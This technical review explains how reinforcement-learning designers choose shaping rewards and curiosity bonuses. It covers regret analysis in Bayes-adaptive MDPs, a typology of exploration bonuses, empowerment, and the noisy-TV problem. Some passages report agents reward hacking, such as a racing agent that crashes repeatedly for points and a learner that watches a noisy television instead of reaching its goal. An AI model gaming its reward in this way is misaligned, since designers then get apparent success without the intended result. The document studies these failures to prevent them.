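According to the lemma, wrong estimates cause regret only if they change what the learner does. A learner that overrates every action by 1,000 has no regret as a result. A bonus can therefore be smaller than the missing value, as long as it changes the learner's choice.

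Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 8 for a bite at the bush, which disappears after the first bite, and the caterpillar plans as if the bonus will stay at its present level. Committing to the bush now appears to be worth

280 + 8 × 0.95/0.05 = 432

This is more than 420, so the caterpillar goes to the bush and takes a bite. The bonus then disappears. The caterpillar stays if there is food and returns to the weed if there isn't. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar would do the same, and the expected extrinsic return is 600. The learner still misjudges the value of the bush, but it now makes two errors that offset each other. It ignores the option to leave, and it wrongly expects the bonus to last. A bonus below about 7.4 would not have changed the caterpillar's behavior.

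A larger bonus that never disappears does harm. If the caterpillar gets a bonus of 20 for every bite at the bush, whether or not there is food, staying at an empty bush appears to be worth 20/0.05 = 400, while going back to the weed appears to be worth only 394. The caterpillar correctly goes to look at the bush, but then never leaves, even if the bush is empty. Its expected extrinsic return is 280, and its regret rises from 180 without a bonus to 320 with it. Improving one choice can thus lead the learner to states where it makes worse choices, so a designer has to consider the whole path.

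Whether the caterpillar should check the bush depends on the prior. If the bush had food in only 2% of environments, checking it would be worth about 400, less than staying on the weed. Any bonus large enough to send the caterpillar to the bush would then reduce its average return. In this account, whether a bonus helps depends on the learner and the range of environments. It helps if it moves the learner's choices towards the Bayes-optimal ones.

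The lemma is therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. To calculate the regret, a designer needs V\* and Q\*, and if these are known, the agent could just act on them. In larger problems, the designer has to use general knowledge of the domain to judge whether the bonus favours the right choices.

### Rewards chosen for the designer's goal

The idea that the best reward depends on both the learner and its environments is older. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) explains it by analogy with evolution. Animals explore and play although this brings them no food at the time, presumably because this behavior helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, a designer could choose the reward that makes an agent do best by the designer's own measure, even if the reward differs from that measure. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* (Barto, Singh and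 Lewis) restates the framework, which has a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments and a *fitness function* that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it.

Barto and colleagues tested this on a grid of 36 cells with a box in two of its four corners, which makes six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one time step to eat the food before it escapes, and the box then stays open until it closes by chance. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food during the first half. The agent used Q-learning, and the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes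 were open.

The best of these reward functions also rewarded opening boxes. A hungry agent received −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box was worth 0.04 more than not opening one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready when the food appeared. They ate more than agents with the best reward based on food alone. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

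Even the best reward based on food alone differed from the fitness function. It gave hungry agents a small penalty at every step, which made their initial estimates of about zero too optimistic, so they explored more. Wiewiora described the same effect for initial values.

Barto and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success. Lidayan and colleagues judge reward functions by the same standard, average performance across a distribution of environments. A search through 54,000 reward functions identifies the one that performs best, but doesn't show which of the agent's choices that function improved. The regret lemma can be used to identify those choices, at least where the BAMDP is small enough to solve.

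### A bonus for what the planner ignores

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the caterpillar's problem. Their agent has a prior and updates it correctly, but to save computation it plans in the average of all the environments it considers possible, with its beliefs held fixed. It thus makes the certainty-equivalent mistake. They add a bonus to make up for the information that this planning leaves out:

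β_R · σ_R + β_P · √(Σ σ_P²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the reward for an action, each σ_P is the standard deviation of its beliefs about the probability of a particular next state, and the two β are weights. The bonus measures what the agent does not know rather than how random the world is, so an agent that knows a coin is fair gets no bonus for tossing it.

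In the caterpillar's case, the reward at the bush is 150 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so σ_R is 45. A weight of 0.2 gives a bonus of 9, which is enough to send the caterpillar to the bush. After one bite, the caterpillar knows the reward, so the bonus falls to zero.

Sorg and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights and a slightly modified algorithm, the agent will very likely act nearly optimally in its true environment on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with quantities such as the required accuracy, if experience in one part of the environment does not increase the experience needed elsewhere.

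They also tested the bonus on *Hunt the Wumpus*, a game set in a four-by-four grid of cave cells. A monster hides in one cell, and each cell has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent can smell the monster and feel a draught from a pit from a neighbouring cell, but can't tell which direction they come from. It has one arrow, earns 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 on every other step. Each agent had only one life, so it could not use what it learned from dying.

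Over 500 games, the agent with the variance bonus earned 0.508 on average, compared with 0.266 for the same planner without a bonus. Agents with the two count-based bonuses, whose weights were tuned for the game, earned about 0.29. When the researchers made the 1/√N bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. The result of turning is known in advance, so the variance bonus for it is zero, but turning in a new cell still raises the agent's counts and so earns the count-based bonus.

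Even the variance bonus did not make the agent Bayes-optimal. The agent sometimes looked for a few more pits after it had located the monster.

Sorg and colleagues already had the idea that a bonus makes up for a planner's failure to account for its own future learning. Their method requires an agent with an explicit prior and doesn't cover task-specific shaping, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal.

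### Potentials over beliefs

The idea of shaping a BAMDP was not new either. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that a BAMDP is an MDP whose states include the agent's beliefs b, and they write the potential-based bonus accordingly:

γΦ(s′, b′) − Φ(s, b)

Their agent plans each move by building a tree of possible futures, but it has time to build only a small one. The bonus steers the search towards promising branches. One of their potentials draws ten environments from the agent's current beliefs, solves each one, and averages the value of the agent's position across them. Another solves a single optimistic environment, in which actions the agent has seldom tried earn extra reward. Neither requires the designer to know anything about the actual environment.

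In a ten-by-ten grid, the best potential raised the total reward over 2,000 steps from 21.4 to 28.2. In a larger maze where the agent had to collect flags, the total rose from 772 to 937. When Kim and colleagues repeated the grid test with a more informative prior, the total rose less, from 33.9 to 36.3. In a chain of five states, where a small tree was enough to find good actions, shaping made almost no difference.

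The planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch. Kim and colleagues also proved that if the designer subtracts the potential from both bounds at the start, the planner explores exactly the same tree as it would without shaping. They therefore lowered the upper bounds by a constant instead.

Two years earlier, Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, had defined potentials over beliefs for a related problem, the partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent knows the rules of its environment but cannot see its full state. A BAMDP is a special case in which the hidden part of the state is the environment's rules. One of their potentials measures how certain the agent is, so the agent earns a bonus for becoming more certain.

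They tested several potentials on a task in which a robot must check rocks of unknown quality, sample only the good ones and then leave the area. The robot receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock or for leaving, and −10 for sampling a bad rock. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead tends to take the certain 10 for leaving. It earned much more with a potential that favoured learning about all the rocks before leaving, and no potential made it perform significantly worse.

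The potentials of both groups help agents that cannot look far enough ahead. With unlimited time to plan, neither agent would need them.

Marom and Rosman, in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also use Bayesian beliefs, but they change the reward itself. The designer states in advance what reward to expect for a transition, and the agent learns from a mixture of this guess and the rewards it has actually received. If the guess is μ₀ and the true reward is always μ, then after n visits the agent receives

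(λμ₀ + nμ) / (λ + n)

where λ sets how slowly the guess fades. With λ = 4, a guess of 10 and a true reward of 0, the agent receives 5 after four visits and 1 after 36. The extra reward can take any form, because it disappears with experience. Under standard conditions, Q-learning still finds the original optimal policy, provided that the designer's initial beliefs did not rule out the true rewards.

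### What the BAMDP account adds

Kim and colleagues had thus already written a shaping reward over the enlarged state but, as Lidayan and colleagues point out, had not proved that the classical guarantee carries over. This does not follow automatically, because rewards in a BAMDP are part of the history. They are evidence about which environment the agent is in, so changing them could change what the agent believes. Kim and colleagues' agents did not have this problem because they knew the reward function from the start. Lidayan and colleagues keep the pseudo-rewards out of the history, reasoning that a known formula carries no information, and prove that potential-based shaping over histories preserves Bayes-optimal behaviour.

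Lidayan and colleagues also apply the idea much more widely. Sorg, Kim and Eck and their colleagues each designed a bonus for a planner that holds explicit beliefs. The regret lemma requires only that a learner act on any estimate of value, so the account extends to neural networks without explicit beliefs and to bonuses that designers chose by intuition. A learner can misjudge an enlarged state because it ignores the value of information or because it starts with a wrong estimate of a position's value, and Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by which of these errors they correct.

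## Which misjudgements do different bonuses correct?

To separate these two kinds of misjudgement, Lidayan and colleagues split the value of an enlarged state ⟨s, h⟩ into two parts. The *value of opportunity*, or VOO, is the best expected return from position s for a learner that has only its initial beliefs:

VOO = V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

Here h₀ is the history before the first action. The *value of information*, or VOI, is the difference that the learner's experience since then has made:

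VOI = V\*(⟨s, h⟩) − V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

VOI and VOO add up to V\*(⟨s, h⟩), the best expected return given everything the learner knows, because VOI is defined by subtracting a term equal to VOO.

VOO depends only on where the learner is. If the maze robot knows from the start where the exit is, cells closer to it have a higher VOO. A cell beside an icy cliff edge has a low VOO. When only one maze is possible, VOO is the ordinary optimal value of each cell, which Ng and colleagues suggested as a potential. VOI also depends on the learner's history. A robot that has watched television for an hour has a longer history, but its VOI is zero if nothing it saw can help it earn more reward.

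### What an empty bush is worth knowing

Suppose the caterpillar has tasted the bush and returned to the weed. Lidayan and colleagues do not calculate its VOI, but the figures can be calculated from the returns in the previous section.

| What the caterpillar knows on the weed | Best expected return | VOO | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial 10% chance of food | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| The bush is empty | 420 | 600 | −180 |
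| The bush has food | 2,845 | 600 | 2,245 |

The bush is empty in nine environments out of ten, so the average VOI is

0.9 × (−180) + 0.1 × 2,245 = 62.5

Under this definition, information has a negative value when it is bad news. The caterpillar's discovery only showed that the initial estimate of 600 was too high for this environment. But VOI cannot be negative when averaged over everything the caterpillar might have found, because a Bayes-optimal learner could always act as it would have without the discovery.

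The 62.5 is how much better it is to already know the answer than to still have to find out. It is not the profit from making the trip, because the initial 600 already includes 180 for the option of checking the bush.

A disappointing discovery can also have a positive VOI. Suppose a prize of 1 is certain to be behind one of three doors, the robot can open one door per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the robot's expected return is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.90. After it opens an empty door, its expected return rises to (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, because fewer doors remain. By contrast, the empty bush lowers the caterpillar's expectations because there may be no food anywhere except on the weed.

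The definitions don't fit the two errors as neatly as their names suggest. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar that is at the bush but has not yet taken a bite values its position at 394, while the true value is 637. It has no experience yet, so its VOI is zero and the whole 637 is VOO. It therefore formally underestimates VOO, even though its beliefs about the bush are correct and its only mistake is to ignore what it would learn from a bite. This happens because the best return under initial beliefs includes the benefit of all future learning.

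Lidayan and colleagues use the two terms more loosely when they sort bonuses. In their typology, a bonus signals VOI if it rewards gathering useful experience, and VOO if it indicates which positions are good or bad.

### The typology

A signal is *attractive* if it raises the reward where the learner would otherwise expect too little, and *repulsive* if it lowers the reward where the learner would otherwise expect too much.

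| | No VOO signal | Repulsive VOO signal | Attractive VOO signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attractive VOI signal** | Prediction error, visit counts, entropy bonus, skill discovery, information gain | Empowerment, information capture | Optimism bonus, reward for completing a subtask for the first time |
| **No VOI signal** | | Surprise penalty, information cost, penalty for joint angles | Closeness to a goal, reaching subgoals, possession of a ball |

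The bonuses that signal only VOI correct the mistake of planning as if there were nothing more to learn. A designer who chooses one is guessing what makes an experience useful. Prediction error is a good guess if the environment has little randomness and most of what the agent can learn is relevant to the task. Visit counts suit environments where unfamiliar places are worth exploring. Information gain works well where everything about the environment is worth knowing. An entropy bonus helps an agent that has settled on a mediocre policy and needs to try other actions.

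Skill discovery needs more explanation. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The agent draws a skill g at random, which at first is just a label that its policy receives as an extra input. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at the state the agent reaches and estimates the probability q(g | s′) that the agent was using that skill. The agent's reward is

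log q(g | s′)

With two equally likely skills, a discriminator that can only guess gives the agent a reward of log₂(1/2), or −1 bit. One that identifies the skill with certainty gives it 0. The agent therefore gets a higher reward if each skill leads to its own part of the environment. The bonus signals VOI if a varied, controllable set of skills is useful for the tasks ahead. But according to Aubret and colleagues, agents trained this way tend to stay near their starting point. The discriminator can detect small differences within a small area more easily than the policy can learn to reach a new area.

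Attractive VOO signals correct a learner that does not know which positions are promising. Suppose the goal is in a different place in each environment, but the agent can see it from the start. The agent learns nothing by walking towards it, so VOI stays the same, but VOO rises with every step. A reward for each step closer saves the learner from having to discover that positions nearer the goal are more promising. Rewards for subgoals help in the same way, as in the task where Ng and colleagues based the potential on how many flags the agent had collected. Similarly, a designer training a robot to dribble a ball knows that the robot should stay near the ball, and rewards it for doing so.

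A designer with a small table of values could enter such knowledge directly, as Wiewiora recommends. Lidayan and colleagues point out that this is hard to do with a neural network before training, so a pseudo-reward is a convenient substitute.

Repulsive VOO signals help agents that do not expect danger. A surprise penalty can keep a driverless car away from vehicles that move erratically, and an information cost also penalises unpredictable states and transitions. A robot's designer may penalise joint angles outside a permitted range. In each case, the agent could learn what to avoid from the extrinsic reward, but only by having accidents.

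Two kinds of bonus in the table signal both VOI and attractive VOO. An optimism bonus favours actions whose value might turn out to be high, so it rewards the agent for learning about them and for reaching places that may be good. The other kind comes from *Crafter*, a game in which the player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine a diamond. The agent earns a reward the first time it chops wood. It has then learned how to get a material it will need again, and it also has some of the wood it needs for the pickaxe.

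### Splitting empowerment in two

Researchers had usually explained empowerment as a drive towards places of maximum influence, such as the middle of a room or a junction of corridors. Lidayan and colleagues cite experiments that this explanation does not fully cover. The agent avoided predators that chased it or built a barricade against lava flowing towards it, even if this left it in a tiny corner of the room.

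They explain this by treating the formula as the sum of two signals:

H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

The first term rewards the agent for varying its actions, much like an entropy bonus, so they class it as attractive VOI. It encourages the agent to try actions such as placing a barricade. The second term is highest when lava engulfs the agent, because its actions then no longer have any predictable effect. Subtracting this term discourages the agent from entering such states, so they class it as repulsive VOO.

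This split is not the only possible one. Aubret and colleagues give the standard identity for this kind of quantity, which allows a designer to exchange the roles of actions and results:

H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | a, s)

Now the first term measures how varied the results are, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is when the action is known. The two versions always give the same total. The table applies both versions to the maze robot, which chooses its four moves at random. In the last row, the robot is at an icy crossroads and slides into one of the four neighbouring cells at random, whichever way it tries to go. All figures are in bits.

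| Position | Variety of actions | Uncertainty about the action, given the result | Variety of results | Uncertainty about the result, given the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Trapped, unable to move | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy crossroads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the original version, the variety of actions is 2 bits everywhere, so all differences between positions come from the supposed warning signal. In the exchanged version, the dead end scores below the crossroads only because it offers fewer different results, which a designer could read as a weaker attraction with no warning involved. This version also distinguishes the trapped robot, which has no options, from the robot on the ice, which has options but no control.

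The algebra can therefore be read in more than one way. Lidayan and colleagues' reading explains why an agent might hide in a corner, but so does the simpler observation that an engulfed agent has no influence. They suggest empowerment could suit agents that keep learning in open-ended worlds, because it combines exploration with caution. Designers have mostly tested it in small environments, and Aubret and colleagues left it out of their survey because they knew of no successful use of it for exploration in complex ones.

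*Information capture* also combines two signals. One rewards the agent for uncertainty in its beliefs, which encourages it to explore. The other penalizes the entropy of the situations the agent experiences, which is low when the agent has its surroundings under control.

### Why a bonus misleads

The regret lemma shows when any of these signals will do harm. Suppose a learner prefers action b to action a, and pseudo-rewards raise its estimates of the two by B(a) and B(b). The learner switches to a if

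B(a) − B(b) > Q̂(b) − Q̂(a)

The switch reduces the loss at that step if Q\*(a) is higher than Q\*(b), and increases it if Q\*(a) is lower. Because Q\* can't feasibly be computed in larger problems, the bonus has to depend on something easier to measure, such as novelty or predictability. The bonus misleads the agent when that measure does not track the value it stands for in the environments the agent will face.

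An information gain bonus can reward the caterpillar for knowledge that can't increase its return. If the caterpillar learns that the bush is empty, its information gain is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If it finds food, the gain is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. The average is about 0.47 bits. If the food at the bush were worth 1 per bite instead of 150, the average gain would be the same, but VOI would be zero because the caterpillar would be better off on the weed whatever it found.

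Repulsive signals fail in the same way. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi whose passengers often want to go to Times Square. Driving there is safe, but the designer has included the square's changing advertisements in the surprise penalty, so the taxi takes long detours to avoid them. The designer could fix this by penalising only surprises that could cause an accident, such as unexpected movements of other vehicles. In an environment with no dangers, the same penalty can make an agent stare at a wall to avoid surprises.

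An attractive VOO signal may also be a poor substitute for the goal. Points are a good guide in *Pong*, where the player with more points wins. But in a racing game whose designers wanted the agent to finish first, the agent learned to crash repeatedly because this earned more points.

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead the agent if the designer gives it too much weight. A moderate entropy bonus encourages the agent to try neglected actions, but a very large one makes it act almost at random, so it rarely reaches interesting states. A robot might damage its joints by overextending them if the bonus for the extra entropy exceeded the penalty for the damage.

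Lidayan and colleagues do not say how closely a bonus must match the value it represents, or how to measure the match. This makes the diagnosis easy to apply after a failure, since any harmful bonus must have favoured a worse action somewhere. The diagnosis is more informative if the designer states in advance which value the bonus represents and where the two might differ. The taxi's designer, for example, could have listed the harmless sources of surprise on its routes before training began.

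### Other ways of sorting bonuses

Earlier typologies sort bonuses by what they calculate. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, set out a formal typology of intrinsic rewards for robots, and gave the formulas again a year later in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*. They have three classes:

- *Knowledge-based* rewards compare what the robot expected with what happened.
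- *Competence-based* rewards compare a goal that the robot has set itself with the result it achieved.
- *Morphological* rewards depend on relations between signals that the robot receives at the same moment, for example when many of its sensors change together.

One competence-based reward depends on how much the robot improves. If the robot missed its target by 10 centimetres on the last attempt and misses by 4 centimetres now, its reward is proportional to the 6-centimetre improvement. It gets no reward for goals it has mastered or goals at which it makes no progress.

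The knowledge-based class includes a novelty reward (C · E), a familiarity reward (C / E) and empowerment, where E is the size of the prediction error and C is a constant. The first two formulas are closely related, but the novelty reward sends a robot towards the unknown and the familiarity reward keeps it away. Lidayan and colleagues put prediction error, surprise penalties and empowerment in three different cells of their table because each corrects a different combination of misjudgements.

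Oudeyer and Kaplan also use a narrower definition of intrinsic motivation, under which a reward must not depend on what the robot's signals mean. A reward for finding surprising situations meets this definition. Rewards for finding food, approaching a ball or keeping joints within a safe range do not, because the designer has to know which signals describe the food, the ball or the joints. The typology is therefore little help in choosing between a curiosity bonus and a task-specific one.

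Aubret and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into surprise, novelty and skill learning. They define surprise as information about how the environment works, and novelty, roughly, as information about which states exist. Skill learning concerns the link between the agent's goals and the states it reaches. Lidayan and colleagues object that this classification covers only bonuses that signal the value of information (VOI). It also leaves out the range of environments an agent may face, so it cannot explain which bonus suits which domain.

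The objection is fair, but the survey makes distinctions that the BAMDP table lacks. Prediction error, pseudo-counts and skill discovery share one cell of that table, although they behave very differently. Aubret and colleagues collected scores for *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a prediction-error bonus on features from an inverse model reached about 160 points after 100 million steps, while one with pseudo-counts reached 3,459 after 100 million frames. They think such results support the idea that novelty matches the game's rewards better than surprise does.

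These scores come from different papers, and other choices also affected them. With different features, an agent using prediction error reached 2,276 points after 50 million steps. Random network distillation scored 377 after 50 million steps in one paper and 8,152 after 490 million in another. A designer who knows that a bonus signals VOI can therefore predict little about how well it will work.

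Bahrpeyma proposes a newer scheme that sorts adaptive rewards by how they change during training, what information drives the change, and what guarantee they carry. Unlike VOI and VOO, it helps determine whether a bonus could change the optimal policy, but it does not show which of the learner's errors the bonus is meant to correct.

### How far the sorting depends on judgement

The definitions suggest a simple test for placing a bonus in the table. VOO depends only on the agent's position, while VOI also depends on its history, so a designer could check whether the bonus uses that history. The test works for *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a car in a valley must first drive up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Lidayan and colleagues treat the car's current distance from the lowest point as a signal of VOO. They treat the greatest distance it has reached in training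 as a signal of VOI, because it shows how much the agent has learned about getting uphill.

The test gives the wrong answer for other bonuses. The surprise penalty of Berseth and colleagues uses a probability model that changes with experience, but the table lists it under VOO alone. Empowerment is fixed for each cell of a known maze if the robot moves at random, but the table lists it under VOI. A bonus's place in the table depends on the designer's reason for expecting it to help.

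Optimism bonuses are a doubtful case for another reason. Lidayan and colleagues class the variance-based bonus of Sorg and colleagues as an optimism bonus, which signals both VOI and attractive VOO. For the caterpillar's first bite, this bonus depends on a standard deviation of 45, which would be the same if the bush had food in 90% of environments, or if there were a 10% chance of a reward of −150 instead of 150. The bonus alone therefore doesn't distinguish promising places from dangerous ones, and it could equally well be classed as a pure VOI signal. It becomes optimistic only when combined with the expected reward.

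The table also has no row for learners that overestimate VOI, although Lidayan and colleagues describe such a case. They trained a program to produce learners for a game with two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Each learner had only ten pulls and at first spent too many of them trying both machines. The researchers corrected this with a pseudo-reward based on how often a learner had pulled the first machine to pay out, which made further exploration look less attractive. A row for repulsive VOI signals would cover this case.

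The same bonus formula can belong in different cells in different domains. Suppose a designer rewards the maze robot for approaching a lamp. If the lamp always hangs over the exit, the bonus signals VOO. If it always hangs over a map of the maze, the bonus signals VOI, because the robot goes there to learn something. If the lamps are only decoration, the bonus signals neither and just delays the robot.

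## Why does a curious agent get stuck in front of a noisy television?

The noisy TV problem takes its name from a television that shows random static. An agent can never predict the next picture, so a bonus for prediction errors may not fade the way the maze robot's count bonus did. The agent may then stay in front of the screen for the rest of its training.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to 1991. Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors that year, and a second paper from the same year raised the difficulty with random events. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its errors instead. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues returned to rewarding the errors themselves and relied on a better choice of prediction target to exclude the noise.

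The noisy television was a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues built one for their large-scale curiosity study. They had not encountered the problem in their games, so they tested it in a simulated three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It earned a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time.

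Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. They tested two versions of the bonus with different *features*, the list of numbers that the forward model predicts. One used the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues, and the other used *random features*, which come from a network with random weights that never change.

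The television drastically slowed learning in this maze with both kinds of features, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

### Noise that learning cannot remove

A prediction can fail because of *epistemic* or *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more experience would reduce, such as not knowing what is behind a door. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more experience does not reduce it.

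Suppose a gauge on the maze wall shows a fixed number plus random noise with a variance of 1. The robot predicts the next reading by averaging the n readings it has taken so far. Its expected squared error is

1 + 1/n

The expected squared error after n readings is 1 + 1/n, where the 1 comes from the noise and the 1/n from the robot's remaining ignorance of the fixed number. The error is 2 after one reading, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. By then the robot has learned almost everything it can about the gauge, but a bonus equal to the squared error has fallen by only about half. In an ordinary corridor, where every move has the same result each time, the error falls to zero, so the gauge becomes more attractive by comparison as the robot learns the rest of the maze.

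A better forward model would not solve this. In its general form, the bonus in the large-scale study is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent will look for the most random thing it can find. If a television's channels are equally likely, each switch earns the agent one bit on average with two channels and three bits with eight.

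According to Burda and colleagues, the same problem can arise without true randomness if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found an example in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The banks move to new places whenever the car leaves a maze and enters again.

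An agent trained only on the Curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. This behavior happened to earn a high score because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. But the car covered much less of the maze as the score rose, so a designer who looked only at the score would have wrongly concluded that the agent was exploring well.

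### A television in eight states

Lidayan and colleagues reduce the problem to eight states in a row, numbered S0 to S7. Each episode starts at S0 and lasts eight steps, and the only extrinsic reward is at S7. The agent can move left, move right or watch television. Watching has an effect only in S1 and S2, where it puts the agent in one of those two states with equal probability.

The forward model counts what has followed each action in each state, and predicts the most frequent result. For moves to the left or right, one observation is enough to make it correct from then on. For watching television in S1 or S2, it is wrong half the time, however long it trains. The bonus depends on the distance between the predicted state ŝ′ and the actual one:

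(η/2) · |ŝ′ − s′|

S1 and S2 are one step apart, so a wrong prediction earns η/2 and a correct one earns nothing. The expected bonus for watching television is

½ · η/2 = η/4

The agent can earn a curiosity bonus from the noisy television at every step of training, whereas the bonus for an ordinary move disappears once the agent has tried it.

With η = 4, watching earns 1 per step on average. The discount factor is 0.95. An agent that moves to S1 and watches television for the other seven steps of the episode can expect a bonus of

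0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁷ ≈ 5.7

Walking to S7 takes seven steps, so discounting reduces a reward on arrival to about 0.74 of its size. A single reward there would have to exceed about 7.8 to be worth more than watching the television.

Lidayan and colleagues trained a Q-learner that took occasional random actions, and repeated the training 20 times. With η at 4 or more, it reliably settled on watching television. Its shaped return was high, but nearly all of that was bonus, and its extrinsic return was close to zero. In S3, it gave a higher value to moving left, back to the television, than to moving right, towards the reward. Lidayan and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when a learner converges on behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the extrinsic reward.

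The agent thus gets a bonus at every step it watches the television, without any gain in its value of information (VOI). A smaller η would make the television less attractive but would reduce the bonus for useful discoveries in the same proportion. Lidayan and colleagues instead rewrote the bonus in a potential-based form, and the same learner then reached the reward.

### Changing what the agent has to predict

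Whether a remedy works depends on the kind of noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already present in the environment from noise that the agent triggers by its actions.

Features from an inverse model can leave out noise that the agent doesn't affect, such as a screen that flickers whatever the agent does. But they fail when the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. The inverse model has to work out from the images before and after whether the agent pressed the button or did nothing. The only evidence is whether the picture changed, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about the picture, which the forward model cannot predict.

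Random network distillation can keep an agent from getting stuck in front of some televisions with remote controls, because its predictor works on the current image and does not predict the next one. If a television has ten channels, the predictor soon learns all ten, and the bonus fades even though the order of the channels is random.

The method fails if the television never runs out of new images because, as Lidayan and colleagues note, each new image is as novel as the last. They add that an agent that ignores how one state leads to another may neglect places that look familiar but work in an unfamiliar way.

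*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested such a television in a three-dimensional maze with a random layout. The agent carried the television and could watch it at any time, seeing a new image of white noise each time. It earned a reward of 1 for finding a red box. An agent without any bonus ended with an average return of about 0.85, and an agent with a random network distillation bonus did worse.

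Le and colleagues improved the result by rewarding the novelty of the agent's errors instead of their size. A second network learns to reproduce the *surprise*, which is the list of differences between the prediction and the observation, and the bonus is this network's error. If the surprises have no pattern, the network can learn to copy its input to its output, so white noise yields only a small bonus. A short-term memory of surprises from the current episode also reduces the bonus for repeated surprises. With these additions, the average return rose to about 0.9. The gain over having no bonus was small, presumably because random exploration already found the box most of the time.

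A milder version of the noisy television can still waste much of an agent's time. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, used a square maze of four rooms, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They added a third number to the agent's position, which the environment drew at random between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom left room and kept at zero in the other rooms. Once in that room, the agent could influence the number only by leaving.

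They compared two agents over 300,000 steps. One used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, with a random network distillation bonus added to the reward for reaching the goal. The other used a *goal-conditioned* method with no added bonus. It learns a list of numbers to describe each state and heads for states whose descriptions resemble the goal's. When it visits a region without finding the goal, training makes that region's descriptions less like the goal's, so the agent tries elsewhere.

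| | PPO with random network distillation | Goal-conditioned method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 11% | about 8% |
| Cells visited without noise, out of 121 | 82% | 90% |
| Cells visited with noise, out of 371 | 91% | 36% |

The extra 250 cells in the last row differ from ordinary ones only in the random number. The agent with the bonus visited nearly all of them. It also spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the other agent, and kept doing so after it found the goal.

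The success rates differ much less than the behaviour. An agent can lose a lot of time to noise and still solve a small maze, so a designer who measures only success may miss the problem. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two agents also learn differently.

A count-based bonus keeps an agent from getting stuck in front of a noisy television if the designer can count the right thing. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite tests in small grid worlds where such bonuses worked reliably.

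### Subtracting the noise

Since the prediction error contains both noise and ignorance, a designer could estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a network that has two outputs. One is the predicted next image, ŝ′, and the other is the variance σ̂² that it expects around that prediction. The bonus is

(s′ − ŝ′)² − c·σ̂²

averaged over all the pixels, where c is a weight that the designer picks. If the gauge has a squared error of 1.01 and the network correctly estimates the noise at 1, then with c = 1 the bonus is only 0.01.

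The network is trained without labels showing which errors are due to noise. An error adds less to the training loss where the network predicted a high variance, but predicting a high variance also adds a penalty. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a high variance only where it keeps making large errors.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs. With the noise subtracted, the bonus eventually became the same for both kinds of pair.

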